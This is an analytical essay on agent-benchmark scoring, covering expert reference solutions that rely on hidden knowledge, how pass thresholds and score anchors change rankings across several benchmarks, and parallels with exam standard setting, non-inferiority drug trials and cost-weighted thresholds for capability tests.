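A common problem is that the expert solution relies on knowledge the agent never received. Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, describes this problem from his experience reviewing for Terminal-Bench. Task writers know what is wrong with the system because they broke it, so their reference solutions often go straight to the repair. Bercovich wants the solution to first run commands that would reveal the fault to somebody who didn't know about it. If it contains no such steps, the task may depend on information that isn't in the instructions or the environment.

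One example is a task about cleaning up invoices with misspelled entries. The task author's solution matches entries that differ by only a few letters. This looks like a general method, but the author also chose the misspellings and could just as easily have chosen some that it would miss. The solution succeeds because its author knew which misspellings to expect, so an agent that chooses an equally sensible method may fail.

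In the bicycle-rental task, the expert might live in the city and remember that rentals were free for one week in June. If no file mentions this, the agent has no way to make the expert's correction for that week. Suppose the correction raises the expert's score from 0.80 to 0.86. The halfway threshold then rises by 0.03, and an agent that does everything else as well as the expert can no longer reach a threshold set at the expert's score.

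The reference solution in *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) has a large advantage of this kind. One author built it with a language model, working from the complete list of rules that the agents had to discover. Each agent had to build a customer-service system for a business, working out the company's rules from thousands of pages of handbooks, emails and call transcripts, and on some tasks by questioning a simulated client. Shi and colleagues then tested the systems on simulated customers. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, scored 23.9%, and the reference scored 82.2%. Shi and colleagues acknowledge the advantage and describe the reference as an oracle rather than the performance of an average human.

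The reference's head start is probably greatest on the banking tasks, where the reference scored 79.8% and no agent exceeded 9.0%. The bank's rules consist of 2,969 separate facts, and the largest collection of records has about 1,700 files. A human developer who had to find the rules in those files would surely have missed some. But the agents' poor research also explains part of the gap. Each opened fewer than 80 of the files and asked the client at most four questions, even when the client held 20 or more of the requirements. Without a score from a person who started with the same records, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from poor research and how much from the head start.

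The right pass threshold depends on how much the list of rules raised the reference score. With a baseline of 0 and a reference score of 82%, the halfway threshold would be 41%. If a skilled developer without the list would score 60%, the threshold should be 30%.

The reference is still evidence that a good system is possible. It stayed within the benchmark's limit on running costs, and Shi and colleagues checked that every rule could be recovered from the records or the client. The missing knowledge is therefore hard to find, but it can be found, unlike the free week in the bicycle example. A designer can reasonably keep a task like this and measure *e* again with a fresh expert. If a missing fact can't be found, the designer needs to add it to the task's files or get an expert solution that doesn't use it.

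The most reliable way to test whether a reference solution depends on hidden knowledge is to give the task to a second expert who sees only what the agent will see. Reading failed runs is cheaper. Bercovich recommends running an agent about five times and comparing the failures to see whether the task is hard or unfair. If the agent works sensibly in every run but always fails on the same undocumented detail, the reference solution probably relies on information the agent wasn't given.

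### When to replace an expert solution

A designer should replace an expert solution if it used information the agent can't get, fails when others run it, or is clearly weaker than what a second expert achieves under the same conditions. Dong and colleagues cap normalised scores at 3 and suggest that if many runs on a task reach the cap, the reference is probably weak and needs replacing. Many runs reached the cap on four of the 13 Terminal-Bench tasks they reran.

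An expert solution that was good when the designer measured it remains a valid reference after later agents beat it. If *e* was the best that three specialists could do in 40 hours of computation in 2026, a pass still means the same thing in 2028. The task may no longer separate good agents from very good ones, which would be a reason to publish a new version of the benchmark with a higher target. Quietly changing the target in the old version would make its results impossible to compare.

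Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks and an agent passes 30 of them. The designers then replace several expert solutions with stronger ones, and a newer agent passes 28. The newer agent looks worse, but it faced stricter thresholds. If the designers kept the first agent's raw scores, they can apply the new thresholds to them and might find that it would now pass only 24. If they kept only the passes and failures, they would have to rerun the agent, and the company that made the model may have withdrawn it.

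The lower anchor has to stay fixed as well. In *AIRS-Bench*, a normalised score of 0 is the worst result any tested agent produced on the task. Suppose the published record is an accuracy of 0.90, the worst agent reached 0.50 and another agent reached 0.80. On the benchmark's logarithmic scale, the agent with 0.80 accuracy has a normalised score of 0.57. If a new agent then reaches only 0.10 and the designers update the lower anchor, that normalised score rises to 0.68, although the agent's accuracy is still 0.80.

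Dong and colleagues recommend freezing and dating both anchors. When a new version of the benchmark has different tasks, a few agents can link the two versions by attempting both. To test this on ALE-Bench, they split the problems into an "old" half and a harder "new" half. Rerunning only three agents linked the two scales with an accuracy within 1 to 3 points of that from rerunning every old model.

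Jaffe and Sherburn use a similar chain to measure how efficiently a model uses computation. Their three fixed references are GPT-4, Claude Opus 5.0 and the human experts, and they compare each model with the one closest to it in release date. They convert between two references using models that can be compared with both. For example, if a model is twice as efficient as the older reference and half as efficient as the newer one, the newer reference is four times as efficient as the older. They can add a stronger reference later without changing published scores.

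The quality of the conversion depends on the models that provide it. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the ratio between two references varied up to ninefold across tasks, so they estimate it separately for each task. A designer who replaces expert solutions should be equally wary of applying a single correction to the whole benchmark, because a new expert may double the speed of one program without making another any faster.

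## How much do results change when the threshold moves?

Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks and get these normalised scores:

| Agent | Normalised scores |
|---|---|
| X | 0.20, 0.30, 0.52, 0.55, 0.58, 0.61, 0.66, 0.72, 0.74, 0.95 |
| Y | 0.95 on five tasks and 0.10 on the other five |

Raising the threshold α from 0.5 to 0.7 reverses the ranking of agents X and Y on the same runs. X leads by eight passes to five at 0.5, but Y leads by five passes to three at 0.7.

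When the threshold α rises, an agent's pass rate falls by the share of its scores that lie between the old value and the new one. If α rises from 0.5 to 0.7, X loses five passes because it has five scores in that range. Y loses none, because on every task it either nearly matches the expert or barely improves on the baseline. Both agents pass every task when α is 0.10 or lower. X leads above 0.10 and up to 0.58, the two tie above 0.58 and up to 0.61, and Y leads above 0.61 and up to 0.95.

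Both rankings are valid because they suit different uses. X's many partial improvements are worth having if the tasks are programs to speed up and a company benefits from every second saved. Y is the better choice when only near-expert work is usable, especially if its users can tell in advance which tasks it does well.

A pass rate at one threshold is one point on the curve of pass rate against α. A score of 0.58 passes at 58% of the values of α between 0 and 1, so an agent's pass rate averaged over all those values equals its mean normalised score, as long as every score is between 0 and 1. The mean is 0.583 for X and 0.525 for Y. X is slightly better by that measure, but it leads Y by 30 percentage points on one scoreboard and trails by 20 on the other.

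### Apparent jumps in capability

The choice of threshold α can determine how much of an agent's improvement shows up in its pass rate. Suppose an agent scores 0.45 on every task and a new version scores 0.55. At α = 0.5, the pass rate rises from 0% to 100%. At α = 0.4 both versions pass every task, and at α = 0.6 both fail every task, so the pass rate doesn't change.

Real tasks differ in difficulty, which spreads out the scores and makes the jump smaller. If scores are normally distributed across tasks with a standard deviation of 0.10, the same improvement raises the pass rate at α = 0.5 from 31% to 69%. With a standard deviation of 0.20, the pass rate rises from 40% to 60%. Jumps are largest when a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard and its threshold is close to what current agents score.

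Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo made a similar argument about language models in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Other researchers had reported abilities that seemed to be missing from smaller models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. The paper argued that many of these jumps came from metrics that give no credit for a nearly correct answer, such as requiring the whole answer to match exactly. With metrics that gave partial credit, scores rose gradually with model size.

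Agent tasks that require every check to pass can produce the same effect. Suppose a task has 20 checks and an agent passes each one independently with the same probability:

| Chance of passing each check | Chance of passing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

In practice an agent that fails one check often fails related ones too, so the real curve is less steep than this.

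One reply to the 2023 argument is that users may care about the jump itself. A program with one broken line out of 20 may not run at all, so someone who needs a working program does see a sudden change. Another reply is that some jumps remain even with a gradual metric. In 2024 Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang reported in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that on certain tasks, models did no better than guessing until their training loss fell below a particular value, whether or not the metric was continuous. A sudden rise in a pass rate could therefore come from the threshold or from a change in the model's ability, and the underlying scores are the best evidence of which.

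The rule for combining repeated attempts can also make an upgrade look bigger or smaller. *Claw-Eval* gives each model three attempts at every task and reports the mean score, the share of tasks passed at least once, and the share passed all three times. The table shows how much three newer models improved on their predecessors across 161 tasks, in percentage points.

| Upgrade | Mean score | Passed at least once | Passed all three times |
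|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 | +4.0 | +10.5 | +4.4 |
| GLM 5 Turbo to GLM 5.2 | +6.2 | +9.3 | +8.7 |
| GPT 5.4 to GPT 5.6 Sol | +2.1 | +8.5 | +2.7 |

The GLM upgrade produced the largest gain in mean score, but the Claude upgrade produced the largest gain in tasks passed at least once. The share of tasks that Claude never passed fell from 19.2% to 8.7%. A developer could truthfully say that the Claude upgrade raised the score by four points or that it more than halved the share of tasks never passed.

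### Rankings hold up better than pass rates

Designers can test how much their threshold matters by saving every run's score and recomputing the results with other thresholds. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026, *EVERYDAY BENCH*) did this with 1,463 runs of EverydayBench, where a run needs at least 85% overall to pass. The runs came from 19 configurations, each of which attempted all 77 tasks once. A configuration combines a model, a harness and, in most cases, a setting for how much the model reasons.

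| Threshold | Runs that pass | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Rank correlation with the 85% ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.9% | 85.7% | 81.8% | 0.974 |
| 80% | 44.1% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 0.979 |
| 85% | 31.7% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 1 |
| 90% | 18.4% | 33.8% | 33.8% | 0.942 |
| 95% | 7.4% | 11.7% | 15.6% | 0.868 |

The rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Raising the threshold from 75% to 90% barely changes the order of the configurations, but it cuts the share of runs that pass by two thirds, from 54% to 18%. Readers can therefore mostly ignore the exact threshold when comparing these agents. It matters much more when estimating how often agents complete everyday work, because the designers could reasonably have chosen a different threshold.

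A high correlation across 19 configurations doesn't guarantee that any particular two will keep their order, because it mostly reflects the large differences between strong and weak ones. Two configurations in the middle of the table, GPT-6 Luna in OpenAI's Codex harness and GPT-6 Sol in the Qwen Code harness, behave much like X and Y.

| Threshold | Tasks passed by GPT-6 Luna in Codex | Tasks passed by GPT-6 Sol in Qwen Code |
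|---|---|---|
| 75% | 48 | 40 |
| 80% | 36 | 34 |
| 85% | 23 | 25 |
| 90% | 11 | 16 |
| 95% | 4 | 8 |

Luna in Codex ranked eighth of the 19 configurations by mean score, and Sol in Qwen Code ranked seventeenth. But at the official threshold, Sol in Qwen Code is two places ahead because it produces more excellent results, though also more poor ones. With only one attempt at each task, a difference of two tasks could easily be luck, but the lead moves steadily from Luna in Codex to Sol in Qwen Code as the threshold rises.

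The size of one model's lead over another also changes with the threshold. Claude Opus 5.5 passes 2.9 times as many tasks as Qwen3.7-Plus at a 75% threshold, six times as many at 85%, and three times as many at 95%. A statement such as "six times as many tasks completed" is therefore only meaningful when the threshold is given.

The threshold can even affect whether an experiment seems to have worked. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Sol in Codex with different amounts of reasoning. Moving from low to medium effort raised the number of passes from 45 to 55 at the 75% threshold, but lowered it from 23 to 22 at the official 85% threshold. A reader of the official results would conclude that the extra reasoning didn't help, although it seems to have lifted a good number of runs from poor to fairly good.

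EverydayBench also requires that no component of the rubric score below 3 out of 5, but this has little effect on which runs pass, because runs that reach 85% overall rarely have a component that weak. Removing the requirement would have let only five more of the 1,463 runs pass, and raising the minimum to 4 would have lowered the pass rate from 31.7% to 28.8%.

Pass rates can also change under a fixed threshold if the scoring conditions change. EverydayBench's scorer checks claims against live web pages, where prices and availability change. When Huang and colleagues rescored a fixed set of runs, the average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30. If every score fell by six points, as many runs would fail as if the threshold had risen by six points. The decline was probably uneven across tasks, but an agent scored a month late still faces a stricter test than one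 scored immediately.

#### Claw-Eval and the weights behind a score

The official threshold in *Claw-Eval* is 0.75, and its designers recomputed the ranking by tasks passed on all three attempts at six other thresholds.

| Threshold | Rank correlation with the 0.75 ranking |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.65 | 0.87 |
| 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 |

These are Kendall correlations, which are based on how many pairs of models swap places. They are usually lower than Spearman correlations for a similar amount of reordering, so they aren't directly comparable with the Spearman correlations in the EverydayBench table. If there are no ties, about three of the 91 pairs among the 14 models swap when the threshold moves from 0.75 to 0.80, and about 12 swap when it moves to 0.90.

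The designers also tested the weights in the scoring formula. For a run that breaks no safety rule, the score is 80% task completion and 20% robustness, which measures whether the agent recovers from errors that the designers inject. The main results come from runs with no injected errors, so every agent gets full marks for robustness. This gives each agent 0.20 to start with, and it needs a completion score of only 0.69 to reach 0.75. It would need 0.50 if the two weights were equal and 0.75 if the score depended only on completion.

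Changing the weights therefore moves the real threshold, even though the published number stays at 0.75. With equal weights, the ranking by mean score correlates with the original at 0.93, but the ranking by tasks passed on all three attempts correlates at only 0.78. The mean-score ranking changes little because every run without a safety violation keeps its place relative to the others, while the pass ranking changes more because some borderline runs cross the threshold and others don't.

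#### CodeHOI and the choice of requirements

In some benchmarks, moving the thresholds hardly changes the pass rate. In *CodeHOI*, Park, Chang and Park (2026) had coding agents write programs that simulate hands handling objects, such as lifting the lid off a pot by its knob. Four models each attempted 80 of these tasks once. A simulation passes if it meets a list of hidden success conditions, the hands touch the right parts of the object, and several physical errors stay within set limits. Park and colleagues changed one limit at a time, then also required a language-model judge to find the result acceptable.

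| Rule | Average share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Original limits | 62.5% |
| A hand may sink 3 mm into an object, not 5 mm | 60.3% |
| Points inside a hand: at most 2% or 10%, not 5% | 62.5% |
| Unsupported object motion: at most 5%, not 10% | 62.2% |
| Unsupported object motion: at most 20%, not 10% | 62.5% |
| Original limits, plus at least 3 out of 5 from the judge on each of four criteria | 49.4% |

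The four models ranked in the same order under every rule. Doubling two of the limits didn't turn any failed result into a pass, so those results must have had other problems too. In EverydayBench, by contrast, many runs scored close to the threshold.

This may be partly because the agents had an automatic checker, which applied the physical checks while they were still writing their programs and listed what to fix. They had probably already repaired many results that narrowly broke a limit. More generally, rescoring shows how old runs would fare under a new threshold, but agents that had known about that threshold might have worked differently.

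Adding the judge changed the results far more than moving any threshold did. The share of tasks solved fell by 22.5 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and by 7.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, and GPT-6 Astra's lead over Sonnet grew from 22.5 to 36.2 points. A designer who tests only small changes to the existing thresholds could therefore conclude that the results are robust, even though a different definition of success would change them a great deal.

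### A threshold separates agents in only one range of ability

The sensitivity tests above moved thresholds modestly, but Dong and colleagues made much larger changes on ALE-Bench's optimisation contests. The benchmark's official score records contest performance as a number and separates the ten best models into three groups that differ by more than chance. When Dong and colleagues instead defined a pass as matching the median human, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems, and all ten ended up in one group.

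The obvious remedy is a higher threshold. A test of this remedy applied several thresholds to 141 models in two groups, 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later.

| Threshold | Groups in the earlier top ten | Earlier models that pass nothing | Groups in the later top ten | Later models that pass nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median human | 1 | 9% | 1 | 0% |
| Contest winner | 1 | 89% | 2 | 73% |
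| Set to separate the earlier models | 2 | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| Set for each task so that half the earlier models pass | 1 | 4% | 1 | 0% |

Setting the threshold at the contest winner's score separates the newest leading models, but 89% of the earlier models and 73% of the later ones then pass no tasks. A model that could beat most human contestants therefore gets the same score as one that could barely solve the problems. The ranking also agrees much less with the models' contest ratings. For the earlier models, the correlation is 0.43, compared with 0.89 when the threshold is the median human's score.

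Setting a separate threshold for each task didn't help either. The last row of the table uses thresholds fitted to the earlier models, and the later top ten still tie because they have moved past nearly all of them. On a fixed set of tasks, raising the threshold moves the range in which the benchmark can tell agents apart but doesn't make it wider. (A new version of a benchmark usually adds harder tasks too, which this experiment doesn't cover. Dong and colleagues also had to reconstruct the release dates of 63 of the later models.)

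A single threshold works well when it lies within the range of the agents' scores. On MLE-bench, where few runs reach a gold medal, counting medals separated the top ten models into four groups, while the graded score that Dong and colleagues propose separated them into only three. A pass rate can also be more informative than a badly constructed average. On SWE-fficiency, counting how often each model matched the expert's speedup separated seven models into four groups, while the official score, an average dominated by a few failed tasks, put all seven in one group.

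When most agents are above the threshold, the results don't show the differences between them. In the Terminal-Bench re-run, three models passed every attempt at the portfolio task, but Claude Opus 5 had a median speedup of 10.9 while the other two had 1.3. Requiring a fivefold speedup would have separated Claude Opus 5 from the others. On another task, recovering a neural network, the same three models had median errors from 0.016 to 0.60, an almost 40-fold difference.

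These differences are large on individual tasks, but they don't produce a clear overall ranking of the models. Across all 13 tasks in the re-run, pass/fail results distinguished three of the six pairs of models, and the measured quantities distinguished four. The extra pair was no longer distinguishable when Dong and colleagues compared only the passing runs. With three attempts per task, the re-run is good evidence that passing runs can differ tenfold, but weak evidence about which model is best.

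Agents with similar pass rates can also differ widely in token use and cost. The ten leading agents on the full Terminal-Bench 2.0 are statistically tied, but among the six that recorded how much text their models processed and produced, the typical amount varied by a factor of 7.3. For the four whose runs Dong and colleagues could price, the median cost per run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47.

### Partial success inside failed runs

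Failed runs can also differ widely in quality. In EverydayBench, about a third of the runs that fail at 85% would have passed at 75%. These runs would have given users most of what they asked for, while other failed runs produced no valid file.

CodeHOI's published averages make it possible to estimate how much its failed runs achieved. Let *p* be the share of tasks a model solves and *c* the average share of success conditions it meets over all tasks. Every solved task meets all its conditions, so the average for the unsolved ones is:

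(*c* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

GPT-6 Astra solved 74% of the tasks and met about 88% of the conditions overall, so it met about 56% of the conditions on the tasks it failed. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which solved 51% of the tasks, met about 67% of the conditions on those it failed. GPT-6 Astra's share is lower probably because the tasks it still fails are the hardest ones. The share of conditions met on failed tasks is therefore a poor way to compare agents unless they fail the same tasks.

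Of the 120 unsolved results from the four models, 32 met every success condition but failed for another reason, such as a hand touching the wrong part of an object or passing through it. Whether those results deserve credit depends on how the motion will be used, since an animator might fix a misplaced finger in a minute, but a robot that copied the same motion could drop the object.

Some designers prefer to give no partial credit. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents 82 tasks modelled on a research intern's work. Each task has several tests, but the main results count a run as successful only if it completes the whole task. Wang and colleagues use the individual tests mainly for case studies and detailed analysis. The best of 16 combinations of model and harness, Claude Opus 4.7 in a simple harness called Mini-SWE-Agent, succeeded 68.3% of the time.

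They argue that scoring individual steps could penalise an agent for finding a valid route the test writer hadn't thought of. That is a real risk when the tests check how an agent worked. But if a run has to pass every test, one badly written test fails a good solution, whereas with partial credit it would lower the score only slightly. All-or-nothing scoring is safest when the tests check only the final result and the designers have confirmed that different correct solutions pass.

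All-or-nothing scoring is also reasonable when the parts of a task are useless separately. If an agent completes only nine of the ten steps needed to restore a database, the service is still not restored. Partial credit fits tasks with independent parts, such as filling in spreadsheet entries, where getting nine of ten right is 90% of the work.

### When a threshold overstates or understates capability

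Whether a pass rate overstates an agent's performance depends on how a reader interprets it. A reader who wants to know how much of the expert's improvement over the baseline an agent typically delivers can judge the pass rate against the mean normalised score, which measures this directly.

| Agent | α | Pass rate | Mean normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 80% | 0.58 |
| X | 0.7 | 30% | 0.58 |
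| Y | 0.5 or 0.7 | 50% | 0.53 |
| Steady agent, old version | 0.5 | 0% | 0.45 |
| Steady agent, new version | 0.5 | 100% | 0.55 |

A threshold overstates capability in this sense when many scores lie just above it, and understates it when many lie just below. The steady agent, which improved from 0.45 to 0.55 on every task, shows both errors. Its old version got no credit for delivering nearly half of the expert's improvement, and its new version got full credit for delivering slightly more than half. A fixed threshold can therefore hide progress for several generations of models, exaggerate it when typical scores cross the threshold, and hide it again afterwards.

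When α is below 1, a reader who takes a pass to mean that the agent matched the expert will probably overestimate how often that happened. At α = 0.5, X passes eight tasks, but it never reaches the expert's score and comes close only once. This mistake is easy to make when a benchmark is promoted for its expert solutions and the threshold fraction appears only in an appendix.

Other readers want to know how often an agent produces something useful. If closing a quarter of the gap is useful, X is useful on nine tasks out of ten, and both thresholds understate how often it is useful. If a product needs at least 90% of the expert's improvement, X is useful on one task and Y on five.

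The threshold can also distort comparisons between agents. When two agents pass nearly everything, as on the portfolio task, their pass rates understate how far the better one is ahead. When one agent's scores are just above the threshold and another's are just below it, their pass rates exaggerate a small difference. On tasks where the gap between the baseline and the expert is small, that difference may be due to random variation.

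## What justifies a threshold, and what should be published with it?

The same runs can give an agent a pass rate of 80% or 30% depending on where the designer sets α, so the designer needs to justify that value. Exam writers have had this problem for much longer. In *Standards and Criteria*, Glass (1976) examined the methods educators used to set pass marks on school and licensing tests and concluded that all were arbitrary. His 1978 journal article making the same argument started a dispute over what "arbitrary" means.

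### Choosing by judgement and choosing without reasons

Gene Glass noticed that specialists chose pass marks casually. One always required two thirds of the answers to be correct because he was a "liberal guy", while others required 70% or 90%. None of them seemed to consider how hard the questions were. On one reading test, two questions tested the same skill, but 88% of second-grade pupils could pick out the word "girl" and only 56% could pick out "firm".

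Glass thought more careful methods did no better. He cited a 1976 experiment by Andrews and Hecht in which eight judges set the pass mark for a 180-question professional examination twice, each time by imagining a barely competent candidate. With the first method, they crossed out the wrong answers such a candidate should recognise and assumed the candidate would guess among the rest. With the second, they sorted the questions by relevance and difficulty and estimated how many in each group the candidate should get right. The first method gave a pass mark of 46% and the second gave 69%. Glass estimated that about 63% of candidates would pass under the first and 7% under the second.

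James Popham, another specialist in educational testing, replied in 1978 that a standard can depend on judgement without being capricious. A pass mark is arbitrary in the sense that somebody has to choose it, but that person can have good reasons for the choice. *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025) describes the debate as short and intense, with no agreed theory at the end of it. However, a growing number of specialists gave up the idea that there is a true pass mark for judges to estimate. Dorn, in *Cut scores and democracy*, attributes to Popham and Michael Scriven the more practical defence that a pass mark is justified if using it improves education, though he isn't sure this summary is fair to them.

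Thresholds based on two anchors avoid one of Glass's complaints, because nobody has to guess how difficult a task is. If a task is easy, its baseline and expert scores are both high, so the threshold is higher too. But α is still a judgement, and choosing 0.5 because it is halfway is much like the specialist's choice of two thirds.

One way to tell whether a threshold was chosen for a reason is to ask what finding would have changed it. If none would have, the designer chose it out of habit. For example, a designer who chose 0.5 with usefulness in mind would have to raise it if the city's transport planners said that bicycle-rental forecasts are useless to them until they close 70% of the gap.

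The experiment with the eight judges also suggests deriving α in two different ways as a check. If the answers are 0.55 and 0.60, the exact method doesn't matter much. If they are 0.4 and 0.8, the designer should publish the pass rates for both.

### Expert judgement of outputs

*BixBench3* based its threshold on what biologists would accept. The biologists compared 25 result files produced by an agent with the published versions and rated each from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 meant the file had real discrepancies but still supported the main interpretation. The files rated 4 or 5 had an average automatic score of 0.80, which became the threshold.

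The ratings provide a reason for this threshold, because different ratings would have produced a different number. They also agreed fairly well with the automatic scores, with a rank correlation of 0.76. But the average score of the acceptable files is an odd threshold, since acceptable files that score below it will fail.

Suppose experts accept six files with scores of 0.62, 0.70, 0.78, 0.84, 0.90 and 0.96, and reject four with scores of 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.55. The accepted files average 0.80, but a threshold of 0.80 would fail three of them. A threshold of 0.60 would pass all six and fail all four rejected files. If the real ratings are similar, the benchmark understates how often agents preserve the meaning of a result, and the best model's score of 0.48 is too low.

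The threshold is also stricter for files scored on several measures, because the scorer multiplies the results together. A file with one measure passes at 0.80, but a file with three needs about 0.93 on each (0.93³ ≈ 0.80).

A threshold calibrated on one model's errors can be too strict for another's. All 25 files came from one model, GLM 5.2, and other models make different mistakes. Claude Opus 5 used the wrong column names in some of its files, so the scorer treated those columns as missing. Opus 5 ranked seventh of the 13 models, but without the three tasks affected by formatting errors it would have been second, almost level with the leader. A biologist might well have recognised the correct numbers under the wrong headings.

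A designer with two anchors could use expert ratings to choose α. They would collect solutions with scores spread between the anchors, hide who or what produced them, and ask the people who would use the results whether they would accept each one. If they accept 20% of the solutions with normalised scores near 0.3, 60% of those near 0.5 and all of those near 0.7, acceptance reaches 50% at about 0.45. The designer could set α there, or higher if users need to rely on nearly every pass.

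### Separating known groups

If the designer already knows which solutions are good and which are bad, the threshold can be the score that best separates them. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) does this for a score from 0 to 100 that measures how a coding agent worked, not only whether its code passed the tests. The score depends on how closely a run resembles other successful runs on the same task, and on whether the agent explored, edited and tested in a sensible order. The paper calls a passing run "Lucky" if it scores below 47 and "Ideal" if it scores at least 70.

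The lower cutoff came from 278 pilot runs, some of which had passed their tests and some of which had failed. For each possible cutoff, they calculated a quantity called Youden's J:

J = share of passing runs at or above the cutoff − share of failing runs at or above the cutoff

If 80% of the passing runs and 35% of the failing runs are above a cutoff, J is 0.45. J was highest at a cutoff of 46.4, which Sahoo and colleagues rounded up to 47. No such evidence supports the upper cutoff of 70, which they say is a reporting convention. They fixed both cutoffs before the main evaluation, in which 10.7% of 1,136 passing runs were Lucky and 20.2% were Ideal.

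The evidence for 47 is weaker than it first seems, because the cutoff was found on one version of the quality score and applied to another. The second version uses different weights and gives every passing run 10 extra points, so the cutoff that best separates the groups could be different. The pilot also used the cutoff to separate passing runs from failing ones, whereas the benchmark uses it to divide the passing runs. A passing run with a low score isn't necessarily lucky, even if it looks more like a typical failure. By the paper's own classification, 15 of the 122 Lucky runs took a valid alternative approach.

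Glass objected to this kind of method because the groups overlap, so any cutoff misclassifies some people. The objection clearly applies here, since the first version of the score correctly classified only 72% of runs as passing or failing in the main evaluation.

Known groups work best when the designer creates them. In the bicycle-rental example, the threshold of 0.77 separates the expert's runs with the weather file from those without it.

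### Preserving a share of a known effect

Medicine has a close equivalent of α. When an effective treatment already exists, giving patients a placebo may be unethical, so researchers compare a new drug with the existing one. Often the new drug's advantage is that it is cheaper, safer or easier to take, and researchers don't expect it to prevent the disease better. They therefore run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new drug is worse by less than a fixed amount called the margin.

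Suppose that 10% of untreated patients have a heart attack within a year and that the existing drug reduces this to 6%. If the new drug has to preserve at least half of that benefit, at most 8% of its patients may have a heart attack. The formula for τ gives the same answer, with the untreated rate as the baseline, the existing drug as the expert solution and α = 0.5:

τ = 10 + 0.5 × (6 − 10) = 8

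The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance on these trials notes that preserving half of the effect is a common choice for heart drugs. That figure comes from clinical judgement about how much of the benefit patients could reasonably give up for the new drug's other advantages. If a benchmark designer copies α = 0.5 from drug trials without a similar argument, the choice is unjustified.

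Drug trials also handle uncertainty more cautiously than most benchmarks. Regulators usually start from the low end of the confidence interval for the existing drug's effect, rather than the best estimate, so that the margin isn't larger than the benefit the drug really provides. Suppose a benchmark's baseline scores 0.70 and its expert scores 0.90, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.16 to 0.24. With α = 0.5, the ordinary formula puts the threshold 0.10 below the expert's score, at 0.80. Using the low end of the interval reduces that margin to half of 0.16, or 0.08, and raises the threshold to 0.82.

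The new drug's result must also be precise enough to rule out a loss larger than the margin. Under an equivalent rule, an agent would pass only if the whole confidence interval for its average score were above the threshold. Suppose an agent averages 0.81 over five runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the threshold is 0.80. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.785 to 0.835, so it fails. With the same average and standard deviation over 25 runs, the interval would start at about 0.802 and the agent would pass. This rule suits a claim that an agent is reliably good enough, but the extra runs use a lot of compute time if each one takes hours.

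A non-inferiority trial usually has no placebo group, so researchers must assume the existing drug still works as well as it did in earlier trials. Benchmark designers can check the equivalent assumption by rerunning the baseline and the expert solution.

Repeatedly replacing the comparison can lower the standard without anyone noticing. If each new drug preserves half the effect of the last one and then becomes the comparison for the next, the third new drug may have only an eighth of the original benefit. The same would happen to a benchmark if its designers kept replacing the reference solution with an agent's solution that had only just passed at α = 0.5. The threshold should always be based on the original expert solution or a better one.

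### The cost of errors

A test can fail an agent that has the ability it looks for, or pass one that lacks it. Youden's J counts the two error rates equally, but the consequences are seldom equally bad. If the designer can put a cost on each error, the best threshold is the one with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost = π × P(capable agent fails) × C_miss + (1 − π) × P(incapable agent passes) × C_alarm

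Here π is the share of tested agents that have the ability, C_miss is the loss from missing it, and C_alarm is the loss from a false alarm.

If both groups' normalised scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, and the capable agents average μ₁ and the incapable ones μ₀, calculus gives the best value of α:

α = (μ₁ + μ₀)/2 + σ²/(μ₁ − μ₀) × ln[(1 − π)C_alarm / (π C_miss)]

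The first term is the midpoint between the two groups' averages, and the second shifts the threshold to make the more serious error less likely. The table shows a constructed example in which capable agents average 0.8, incapable ones average 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.15, and half of the agents are capable.

| Use of the test | Relative cost of errors | Best α | Capable agents that fail | Incapable agents that pass |
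|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral comparison | Equal | 0.60 | 9% | 9% |
| Choosing a product | A wrong pass costs 5 times as much | 0.69 | 23% | 3% |
| Detecting a dangerous ability | A missed ability costs 20 times as much | 0.43 | 0.7% | 42% |

A company that wrongly passes a product gives its customers bad work, but one that wrongly fails a product can keep using its existing methods for a few more months. In a safety test, passing means that the model may have a dangerous ability and needs stronger safeguards. A false alarm leads to some weeks of investigation, whereas missing the ability could lead the developer to release the model without those safeguards. The safety test should therefore have a lower threshold than the product test, even if both use the same tasks. A false-alarm rate of 42% would be too high if every pass led to a ban, but it is reasonable if a pass only leads to a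 closer look.

The best threshold also depends on how common the ability is. If only 10% of the tested agents have it, most passes at a low threshold are false alarms, and the best α for the safety test rises from 0.43 to 0.56. As models improve and the ability becomes more common, the threshold should fall.

Glass anticipated this method as well. He pointed out that somebody still has to judge how bad each kind of error is, and that people will give very different answers. But anyone who chooses a threshold without estimating this still makes the judgement implicitly. In the example above, a designer who sets α at 0.50 is acting as if a missed ability is about six times as bad as a false alarm. Publishing the estimates lets other people disagree with them and calculate what their own would imply.

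Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with the model in February 2026, expresses thresholds for AI research tasks as amounts of expert work. In one task, the model had to speed up a low-level computing routine, and the threshold was a 300-fold speedup, which the card treats as equivalent to 40 hours of an expert's time. The model passed with an experimental harness, reaching a 427-fold speedup. With the standard harness, it achieved less than half that speedup and would have failed.

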